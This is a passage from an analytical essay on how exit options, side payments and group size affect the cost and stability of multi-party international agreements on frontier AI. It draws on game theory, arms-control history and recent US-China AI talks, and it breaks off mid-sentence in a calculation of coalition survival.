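# Exit options and the cost of many-party international agreements on frontier AI

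## What an agreement on frontier AI asks of its parties and how a party can leave

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do that work. Governments, researchers and some of the companies have begun to discuss whether states should jointly limit, slow or inspect it. As with treaties on weapons, trade and pollution, no authority would stand above the states that sign such an agreement, so each would join by choice and could later leave. How easily a party could leave, and how well it would do afterwards, affect what the others must offer to keep it and how much they can demand of it.

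### Compute as the object of control

Most proposals would govern AI through compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run it. Software is free to copy and can cross borders undetected, whereas a large data center is expensive to build and hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that computation can be counted and that very few firms supply the hardware. He compares many steps in the AI supply chain, which have one to three manufacturers, with the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

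Regulators can set a threshold for computation because it can be counted. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. He thought training runs could grow by the same factor again by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. By the time he wrote, several governments had settled on 10^26 FLOP as the threshold above which a system deserved extra scrutiny.

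A compute threshold is a proxy for what regulators care about, a system's capabilities. Belfield concedes that rules tied directly to capabilities would be better, but developers often discover a capability only after training, when someone may already have misused or stolen the model. They know the amount of compute in advance. However, compute is a good guide only while using more of it remains the main way to make systems more capable, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case. Some of the law he built on is also no longer in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order that used the 10^26 figure.

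### What an agreement could require

The lightest obligations concern information and shared standards. Under Belfield's scheme, companies would at first have to notify their government before a frontier training run. Later versions of the rules might require them to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear plants do, and eventually to wait for approval. Independent testers would examine the finished model before release.

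An agreement could go further and require inspections. Data centers could file usage reports, and auditors could check them by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Inspectors could also visit in person to check the hardware for tampering. Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, harmonize and monitor these national systems.

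Parties could also cap the size of training runs, as a proposed treaty against premature superintelligence would do, or pause all runs above a certain size until they had agreed on tests. A cap would stop a company from building the system it had planned, whereas reporting a run requires only some staff time and some loss of secrecy. Treaty scholars use the term *depth* for how far an agreement requires parties to depart from what they would do on their own. A duty not to start a training run is much deeper in this sense than a duty to report it.

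### The basic terms

A *public good* is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. If American and Chinese limits prevented an AI system from disabling hospital networks around the world, hospitals in states that had not signed the agreement would be safer too. Those states would have a reason not to sign, because they would get this protection without accepting any limits themselves.

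A *club good* is a benefit that members share and can deny to non-members. Access to advanced chips would be a club good under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, because only states with a certified system of frontier regulation could import them.

A party's *outside option* is the best result it can get without the agreement, or after leaving it. For a state that cannot buy foreign chips, this depends heavily on what its own factories can make. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip the American company Nvidia may sell there under license, because it was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He judged that industry "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's chip policy, so his estimate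 calls for some caution. If he is right on both points, access to American chips is worth less to China than it once was, but is still worth something.

The *participation constraint* is the condition that a party gains at least as much inside the agreement as from its outside option. A state that expects a gain of 10 from racing ahead alone and 7 from joint restraint will sign only if the other members can give it at least 3 more.

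### Exit

Lawyers usually use "exit" to mean only formal withdrawal. Here it covers four acts, because each lets a party escape the obligations that the other parties carry.

A state can decline to join an agreement. On February 5, 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to bind themselves while adversaries remain unrestricted.

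The same series of summits shows roughly how an agreement's depth affects its membership. Around 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a vaguer text at the 2023 and 2024 meetings, and fewer endorsed the 2026 declaration. Neither text was legally binding, so legal force does not explain the drop. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. But delegates also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies, and one series of summits is not enough evidence to separate the two causes.

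A state can also join and then withdraw. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile defenses. It left in June 2002, after the six months' notice that the treaty required. The withdrawal was lawful and public, and Russia had time to prepare for it.

A party that breaches the agreement in secret gives the others no such warning. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, and then ran a large weapons program behind a civilian front. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992. For most of that time, the Soviet government benefited from other states' restraint while developing the weapons itself.

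The fourth act is to move the regulated activity to a state not bound by the agreement. Chinese firms that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent time on them in data centers abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close that route. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licenses for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A treaty would face the same problem as this one government's export control. The share of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping is called *leakage*, and a firm that relocates may not have broken any rule. The *host state*, on whose territory the data center stands, has part of the power to stop leakage.

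### Where the costs fall

The cost of an agreement has five parts, and the possibility of exit can raise every one of them.

Officials first spend months or years negotiating the text, and the activity it would restrict continues in the meantime. A government that can credibly threaten to leave the talks has less reason to hurry. The military AI declaration came from the third summit in a series that began in 2023, and the two states whose signatures would have mattered most still did not sign it.

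If a state would do better outside the agreement than inside it without inducements, the other parties must make up the difference with chips, technology, money or market access to persuade it to join. Belfield relies on chips throughout, so his scheme depends on his assumption that a state cannot get good chips elsewhere.

Monitoring costs money for auditors, inspectors and secure hardware. A government that opens its data centers to outsiders may also expose secret commercial or military work. Because parties can breach the agreement secretly and AI development can move elsewhere, inspectors must also look for undeclared sites, some of them in states that never agreed to let inspectors in.

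States that enforce an agreement against another state also risk retaliation, which a domestic regulator doesn't face when it halts an unapproved run or cuts off a company's supply of chips. China's commerce ministry, for example, warned of countermeasures in response to the November chip rule. Members that expect retaliation may overlook a breach, and a party that foresees this has less to fear from committing one.

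The last cost is the depth that negotiators give up to keep reluctant parties in. When the text no longer forbids a dangerous activity, the risk from that activity remains, though it appears in no budget. The declaration at A Coruña asked states to share information on their oversight arrangements, but only "where consistent with national security", which leaves each government to decide what it will share. A shallow text also keeps the other four costs low, because it needs few inducements and little inspection, and nobody has much reason to break it. An agreement may therefore have many signatories only because it requires very little of them.

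### What exists now

No binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and no other state is a party to it. The United States and China have a dialogue with each other but no binding treaty on frontier AI development.

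On September 24, 2026, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments published their summit outcomes over the next two days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, which provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel to communicate about incidents. The White House called the subject "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". In the quoted passages, neither state accepts a limit on what it or its companies may build.

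Even the incident channel needs much more negotiation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Before the November talks, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) gave a similar list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"): a common definition of major risk, deadlines for reporting, and some consequence for a side that fails to report, which would bring reporting closer to an obligation.

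Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A party could leave such an understanding with almost no consequences, because there is no text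 to withdraw from and a breach could go unnoticed without monitoring.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27. Earlier in the month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Coverage up to late November describes the preparations but gives no results.

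Analysts expected little more than an exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, a deep agreement would fail the participation constraint for both countries, because the United States would give up its lead and China would give up its chance to catch up.

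## How a party's best alternative sets the price of its participation

If x is a party's payoff inside an agreement and o is its outside option, the participation constraint is

x ≥ o

and it has to hold for every party separately. All these payoffs come out of the agreement's total value, V, which is what the parties gain together after paying for negotiation, inspection and enforcement. They can therefore afford an agreement among n parties only if

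V ≥ o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total to five states. If each could get 15 without it, they need 75 in total to join, which leaves 25 to share. If each could get 21, they need 105, and no division of 100 will satisfy them all. A modest improvement in what each state can get alone is therefore enough to prevent the agreement, even though its total value hasn't changed.

### Side payments

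An agreement with enough total benefit to make joining worthwhile for every state can still fail if the division of benefits leaves some states better off outside. The other parties must then pass some of their gains to those states, a transfer economists call a side payment.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a deal in which a laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The deal can be self-enforcing, because each side may do better by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of coming first are high, though, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A drawback of sharing knowledge is that the laggard keeps it after leaving the deal, and so may have a better outside option than before.

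The payer must also judge whether the other state would hold back without payment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model of two rival powers, in which a laggard with limited capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Paying such a state to hold back would change its behavior very little.

### Whether the others carry on

A party's outside option depends on what the remaining parties do after it leaves. Suppose that each of five states loses 10 by exercising restraint, and that each state's restraint gives all five a safety benefit of 4. If all take part, each gains 20 in safety and loses 10, so the agreement is worth 50 in total. A state that leaves while the other four continue still gains 16 and loses nothing. The five outside options then add up to 80, so the agreement cannot give every state as much as it would get by leaving. If the agreement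 instead collapses when any state leaves, each outside option is 0, and the total of 50 is more than enough to keep every state in.

The parties would therefore like to threaten to end the agreement if anyone leaves. In this example the threat is hard to believe, because the four who remain would still get 6 each by carrying on and nothing by giving up. Unlike in this example, a state that leaves an AI agreement may also gain a head start over rivals who hold back. That makes leaving more attractive, but it also gives those rivals a strong reason to resume development.

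*An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) proposes a way to divide the gains when outsiders benefit from what members do. The scheme always produces at least one stable coalition, meaning a set of members that none wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. It selects the most valuable coalition that transfers could hold together, though this may be much smaller than the full group. Negotiators also cannot rely on bargaining alone to find the best arrangement. In the model of *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options*, very patient parties can reach an efficient result if nobody's outside option depends on what others do, but if outside options do depend on others' actions, every equilibrium of the type studied may waste some of the possible gains.

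### How alternatives divide the gains

Once everyone's minimum is covered, the parties still have to share what is left. The best-known account comes from the mathematician John Nash. He proposed that two bargainers settle where the product of their gains over a disagreement payoff is largest:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

Under the Nash bargaining solution, two sides dividing 100 get 50 each if both would get 0 without a deal. If the first side would instead get 30 without a deal, the solution maximizes (x − 30)(100 − x), where x is the first side's share. The maximum is at x = 65. The first side gets its 30 plus half of the remaining 70, and the second side gets the other 35.

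Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected that economists had too often put outside options directly into this formula. Suppose two equally patient bargainers take turns making offers and would settle at 50:50. If one side has an outside option of 30, it would lose 20 by leaving, so the other side can ignore its threat to leave and the split stays at 50:50. If the option is 60, the other side must offer 60 to prevent a departure but has no reason to offer more, so the split becomes 60:40. Economists call this the outside option principle.

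Which account applies depends on what the parties receive while they have no deal. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that bargaining by alternating offers approaches Nash's solution when there is little pressure to settle quickly, whether from impatience or from the risk that talks will break down. The source of the pressure determines which disagreement payoff to use in the formula. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) use a strike as an example. The income each side has during the strike affects the wage they agree on. By the same logic, a job that a worker could take only by quitting affects the wage only if it is better than the likely settlement.

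If a party would receive a payoff after an accidental breakdown of talks, only part of that payoff counts in setting the split. Its weight is λ/(λ + r), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and r is the rate at which the parties discount the future. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and a breakdown would leave one with 30 and the other with nothing. If talks have a 10% yearly risk of breaking down and the parties discount at 5%, the 30 counts as 20. The first party gets that 20 plus half of the remaining 80, so the split is 60:40.

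States can keep building AI systems while they negotiate, so what they gain from racing resembles the income each side has during a strike. Nash's account is therefore the better guide to a leader's bargaining power, and the leader can expect more than half even if it does not plan to leave the talks. The outside option principle fits alternatives that require ending the talks, such as joining a rival bloc that bars its members from the agreement.

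The experimental evidence is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton reported that the principle predicted their subjects' bargains well compared with the conventional method. In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied more conditions and found that the data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than theory predicted, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Still, behavior tended to shift in the predicted direction when conditions changed.

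The theory predicts even less about agreements with many parties. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a three-player example, due to Avner Shaked, in which any division can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In that case, outside options still set the minimum each party needs, but they no longer predict who gets the rest.

### Would a leading state join?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this kind of reasoning to two rival states. They propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed, or block forbidden computations. They model whether the two states would join an agreement built on such chips, and whether they would stay in it.

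Each state gets 1 if both keep the agreement. If they race instead, there is a chance c of a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over the AI systems, and then both get 0. If they avoid catastrophe, the winner gets W and the loser 0. A state with a chance p of winning therefore values the race at

W × (1 − c) × p

and prefers the agreement if this is less than 1.

The same test covers joining and staying, but p means something different in each. For a state deciding whether to join, p reflects the lead it already has. For a member thinking of cheating, p is the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win, which is close to 50% if the other side notices quickly and responds. Aarne and Petrie argue that chips that enforce the rules automatically could raise this chance, because a state that secretly found a way around the rules would pull ahead while its rival's chips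 were still restricted. They therefore expect an agreement to be more stable if it relies on verification alone, since the other side can then abandon it at once.

For example, they assume that W is at most 1.5 and c is at least 10%. A state indifferent to any gain beyond its present position would have a W near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a W between 2 and 10. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They raise that figure because an uncoordinated race would presumably be more dangerous and could also bring lesser catastrophes. If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, a state prefers the agreement as long as its chance of winning is below 74%.

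Aarne and Petrie claim that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. It would not join if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get inside the agreement. With the other number unchanged, it would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17% or the value of winning below about 1.39. So the claim is true for part of the range they consider, but only by a small margin.

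One proposed answer to a reluctant leader is that the laggard could offer concessions. The laggard's outside option is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27, and the leader's is worth 1.08. The agreement is worth 2, more than their total of 1.35, so it meets the affordability condition. An equal split would give the leader 1, so the laggard would have to concede 0.08 to match the leader's outside option. It would keep 0.92, more than three times what it expects from racing. Under the outside option principle, the laggard would concede only that 0.08. Under Nash's account, with the value of racing as the disagreement payoff, it would concede about 0.41.

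The two states' chances of winning add up to 100%, so their outside options always add up to W × (1 − c). The size of the lead affects which state has to compensate the other. If one state can transfer value to the other without loss, whether both would accept an agreement depends only on the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe. The table applies the model to a leader with an 80% chance of winning.

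| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Leader's outside option | Laggard's outside option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 1.14 | 0.29 | Leader needs a concession of 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Leader needs a concession of 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Leader joins without a concession |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | Leader needs a concession of 0.44 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.54 | No affordable agreement |
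| 3 | 40% | 1.44 | 0.36 | Leader needs a concession of 0.44 |

The result depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure. A government that thought winning was worth 10 times the present balance of power would have to put the chance of catastrophe above 80% before any concession could work. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity, but they write that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if the chance of catastrophe, c, is greater than 1/W, while their own payoffs imply a threshold of 1 − 1/W. For a W of 10, the threshold would be 90% rather than 10%, so the printed formula would make some very fragile agreements look secure.

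Another assumption that favors the agreement is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. The paper concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the laggard's outside option in the main example would rise from 0.27 to about 0.49, and the laggard would offer less.

The second is that the agreement removes the danger, so a higher chance of catastrophe always makes joining more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, shows how this can fail. In the model, more risk shortens the race if stopping ends the risk. But if existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a uniformly higher level of risk can prolong the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

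### When neither side knows who is ahead

The example so far assumes that the two states agree about their chances of winning. If each instead believes it has an 80% chance, each values the race at 1.08. Together they then value their outside options at 2.16, which is more than the agreement is worth, although the true total is still 1.35. Two confident rivals can therefore reject an agreement that would benefit both. Something similar may already be happening if, as Chris McGuire argued, the United States is ahead and China believes it can catch up.

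The gap between rivals can also change how dangerous the race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each state can give up some safety to move faster. If the winner's technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning. A disaster leaves both with 0. When the better performer always wins and both states know the gap Δ between their capabilities, the leader's expected payoff is Δ/η and the laggard's is (1 − η)Δ/η. These payoffs stop rising once the gap reaches η.

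With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's payoff is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. If the gap widens to 0.8, their payoffs rise to 1 and 0.2. The laggard does better when it is further behind because a leader that is far ahead has no need to cut corners on safety, and a disaster would hurt both.

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to later research, but these payoffs are what each state would get without one. A safe outcome is worth 1.2 to the two states together. In the close race they expect only 0.3, so an agreement that made both act safely could add 0.9. With the wide gap they already expect 1.2, so an agreement would add nothing. Close rivals therefore have the most to gain from an agreement, provided they know they are close.

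States often do not know how large the gap is between them and their rivals. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented that race. It is one of four cases they use to illustrate their model, one for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. Four cases are too few to test the model.

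Disclosure can also backfire. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was further along than it had thought and sped up its own delayed program. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory. In that case, states cut safety sharply when they discover that their capabilities are close. The discovery worsens both states' outside options, which makes an agreement easier to reach, but if the talks fail, the race is more dangerous than it was before the disclosure.

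## Why each added party changes the cost and stability of an agreement

Two rivals that misjudge each other's strength can reject an agreement that would benefit both. A third party has its own outside option, makes its own guesses about who is ahead, and is one more state that can leave.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the classic account of group size, that large groups are worse than small ones at providing things that benefit all their members. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone. Each member of a large group gets only a small part of the benefit and can expect nobody to notice if it contributes nothing.

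Part of this argument does not carry over to AI. If a state's restraint lowers the risk of a worldwide disaster, adding states does not dilute the protection, so a state gains as much from its own restraint in a group of 100 as in a group of ten. The benefit to other states grows with the group, but a self-interested state ignores it. Larger groups therefore lose more in total when each member considers only itself.

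### What it costs to get everyone's consent

A rough measure of negotiating effort is the number of pairs of parties that may have to settle something between them. For n parties it is

n(n − 1)/2

Two parties form 1 pair, ten form 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Reaching an agreement takes less work than negotiating separately between every pair, because states often negotiate in blocs, and a chair who circulates a single draft needs only one reply from each party. But a demand from one state can still upset a bargain between two others, and larger groups have more of these bargains.

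In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs. The cost of reaching a decision rises as the rule requires more members to consent. What a member can expect to lose from decisions that others take against its interests is greatest if any single member can act for the whole group, and falls to zero if everyone must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock saw no particular reason why this should be a simple majority, and they expected people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could take away their property. A government that would have to halt its country's most valuable technology projects has similar reasons to want a veto.

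Unanimity protects every member, but it also gives each one bargaining power, because the others cannot replace its consent. Suppose ten states would gain a total of 100 from an agreement that requires all ten signatures. Each can hold out for a larger share, and if each demands even 15, the total is 150 and there is no agreement. If seven signatures were enough, a state that demanded too much could lose its place to one of the other three.

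A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why it matters whether a member can be replaced. Getting six consents from a group of ten is easier than getting six from a group of six, because nobody in the larger group is indispensable. On frontier AI, the United States and China have no substitutes. An agreement between them has only one pair of parties to reconcile, but each can hold out like the last signatory under a unanimity rule. Buchanan and Tullock also expected bargaining to be harder when members differ sharply, since each is then less sure what the others will accept. Such a group would struggle to reach decisions under a rule close to unanimity, but its members distrust each other too much to accept a less demanding one.

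A right to leave lowers both curves. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, people who can move to another town can lose no more from a bad local decision than the cost of moving, so they have little reason to put more than that into winning the argument. A state that can withdraw from an AI agreement at a cost of 5 likewise cannot lose more than 5 from a decision it opposes. It might therefore accept a majority vote on the next compute threshold, whereas a state that cannot leave would insist on a veto.

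The comparison with a town is limited because people who move away stop using the old town's schools, whereas a state that leaves an AI agreement may keep most of the safety that the remaining members provide, while its own projects make those members less safe. The right to leave therefore limits a state's own losses but increases what the other members may lose.

### Why a stable agreement may have only three members

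Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, set out to prove Olson's claim that only small groups can sustain full cooperation. In the simplest version of his model, each of N states chooses whether to exercise restraint. Restraint costs a state c and gives a benefit of b to every state, including itself. If z states exercise restraint, each of them gets

bz − c

and each of the others gets bz. No state wants to hold back alone, because c is greater than b, but all would be better off if everyone did, because c is less than bN.

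Suppose there are ten states, b is 1 and c is 2.5. If all ten hold back, each gets 7.5, and if none does, each gets 0. The states first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then choose whatever is best for them as a group. A single member would lose 1.5 by holding back, and two members would lose 0.5 each, so an agreement with only one or two members would do nothing. Three members would gain 0.5 each. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/b.

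No member has a reason to leave a group of three, because the other two would then give up their restraint and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. Outsiders have no reason to join either, since each already gets 3 from the members' restraint. A fourth member would raise everyone's benefit to 4 but give up 2.5 to do so, leaving it with 1.5. If it had already joined, it would leave, because the other three would continue their restraint and it would get 3 again. The agreement therefore stays at three members, and the ten states together gain 22.5 out of a possible 75.

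Every state would like to be one of the seven outsiders. In Barrett's model, if states decide in turn, the first seven stay out and the last three have to join. A state that thinks others will reach an agreement anyway can gain by announcing early that it will not sign.

The stable group grows as the cost of restraint rises, because members need more partners before restraint is worthwhile. A single departure is then enough to end even a large agreement, which keeps each member in. The table varies only the cost, with ten states and a benefit of 1 throughout.

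| Cost of restraint (c) | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 7.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Barrett concludes that, without an outside enforcer, an agreement can keep all the world's states in only if the gains from full cooperation are small. He applies this to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, which nearly every state has joined. By his account, industrial countries would have wanted to ban the chemicals even without a treaty, because the benefit to each was so large relative to the cost. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members, and the treaty used trade sanctions to deter states from staying out.

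Barrett shows why fear of retaliation may fail to hold a larger group together, even when states deal with each other year after year. Suppose one of ten members breaks the agreement for a year and then offers to return. To make the breach unprofitable, the others demand that it hold back for a year while they do not. During that year each of the nine gets 1, from the offender's restraint alone. If they forgave it at once, each would get 7.5, so they would be strongly tempted to forgive, and a state that foresees this has little to fear. With only three states, the two that punished the offender would get 1 each, compared with 0.5 for forgiving it, so they would carry out the threat. At these costs and benefits, the punishment is credible only among two or three states.

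Barrett also argues that if members can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to deter withdrawal, they can deter cheating too. He assumes that a penalty must be in proportion to the breach, and cheating can harm the other members no more than withdrawal would. But his model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, which fits secret AI development poorly.

Most real agreements have more than three members. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that environmental agreements have 25 member countries on average, and that more than three quarters have over five. These figures are consistent with Barrett's model, which allows for large agreements that achieve little. In the first phase of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, 35 countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of only 5% from 1990 levels.

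The prediction that stable agreements will be small also depends on modeling choices. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists reached this consensus through examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* starts from a standard model in which a stable agreement has at most three members. When countries in the model can trade goods and fuel, stable agreements can be significantly larger, although this is an improvement only if total emissions also fall further. The figure of three is therefore better treated as a warning about the incentive to stay out than as a forecast for AI.

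### Whether the others would stop too

Barrett's result depends on his assumption that when one member leaves, the rest do whatever is then best for them. If one of ten leaves, the other nine carry on. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, assume instead that the remaining members each act alone. In the ten-state example, a state that left would get 9 if the others continued and 0 if they stopped, compared with 7.5 for staying. All ten states would stay if they believed that any exit would end the agreement. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, called the two positions the "Small Stable Coalitions" thesis and the "Grand Stable Coalition" thesis.

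As in the earlier example with five states, the threat to stop is hard to believe because the nine who remain would still get 6.5 each by carrying on.

Chander and Tulkens reply that tolerating a departure is rational only if the leaver is unimportant. When an important state leaves, the others lose so much that it makes more sense for them to threaten to break up, which would deprive the leaver of the benefits it hoped to keep. If the payoffs are yearly and the nine suspend their restraint for one year to bring the tenth state back, each of the nine loses 6.5. The tenth state's return is worth 1 a year to each, so they would need six and a half years to make up that loss. If its return were worth 8 a year to each, they would make up the loss within a year.

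The reply is therefore more persuasive for the United States or China than for a minor member, provided that the suspension brings the leaver back. If it doesn't, the others have given up a year of safety for nothing. They may also be unable to return to their earlier position, because the AI systems that companies build during a suspension will still exist when it ends.

Chander and Tulkens combine the threat with payments. Each state gets back what it spends on cutting pollution, and states contribute in proportion to the damage additional pollution would do them. This gives a state a reason to understate the damage, because it would then pay less. Understating it would also lead the group to agree on smaller cuts, since the group sets the total by adding up the damage its members report. A government that privately thought AI very dangerous could likewise pay less by playing down the danger.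 Chander and Tulkens raise a similar doubt about Eyckmans and Finus's sharing scheme, which they say rewards free riders. A state threatening to leave has little reason to be honest about what would persuade it to stay.

### Harms that add up and harms from a single defector

In the examples so far, benefits add up, so nine states that hold back provide nine tenths of the protection that ten would. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, are like this, because each state that makes its AI companies screen their customers prevents some of the harm, whatever other states do. But a single developer could build a system that nobody can control, or publish a model that helps people make biological weapons. In those cases, restraint by nine capable states might be worth very little if the tenth went ahead.

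In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) named goods whose benefits are not the sum of each member's contribution. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, so any member can limit the benefit to all. With a best-shot good, only the largest single contribution counts. Research on controlling AI systems may be close to a best-shot good, because everyone could use a discovery that one laboratory published. One state willing to pay for such research could be enough, without a large agreement.

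The incentives for a weakest-link good differ from those in Barrett's example. Suppose ten states again pay 2.5 each to hold back, but each gets a benefit of 10 if all of them do so and nothing otherwise. If one state left, the other nine would get nothing for their payments, so they would stop too, and the leaver would lose its net gain of 7.5. Chander and Tulkens's assumption that the others would stop is realistic in this case, and no state can gain by free riding.

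Doubt about the others can still undermine the agreement. If a state thinks that each of the other nine will independently hold back with probability p, its expected gain from holding back is

10 × p⁹ − 2.5

This is positive only if p is above about 0.86. With two states, p would have to exceed 0.25, and with 193, 0.99. A state that was willing to cooperate might therefore refuse to join a large agreement only because it doubted that everyone else would comply. The calculation also leaves out the head start a defector might gain. A state that valued the head start at more than 7.5 would leave even though its departure ended the agreement.

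Large groups also face more risk over time. If each of ten parties stays through any given year with probability 0.98, and exits are independent, the probability that all of them remain for ten years is

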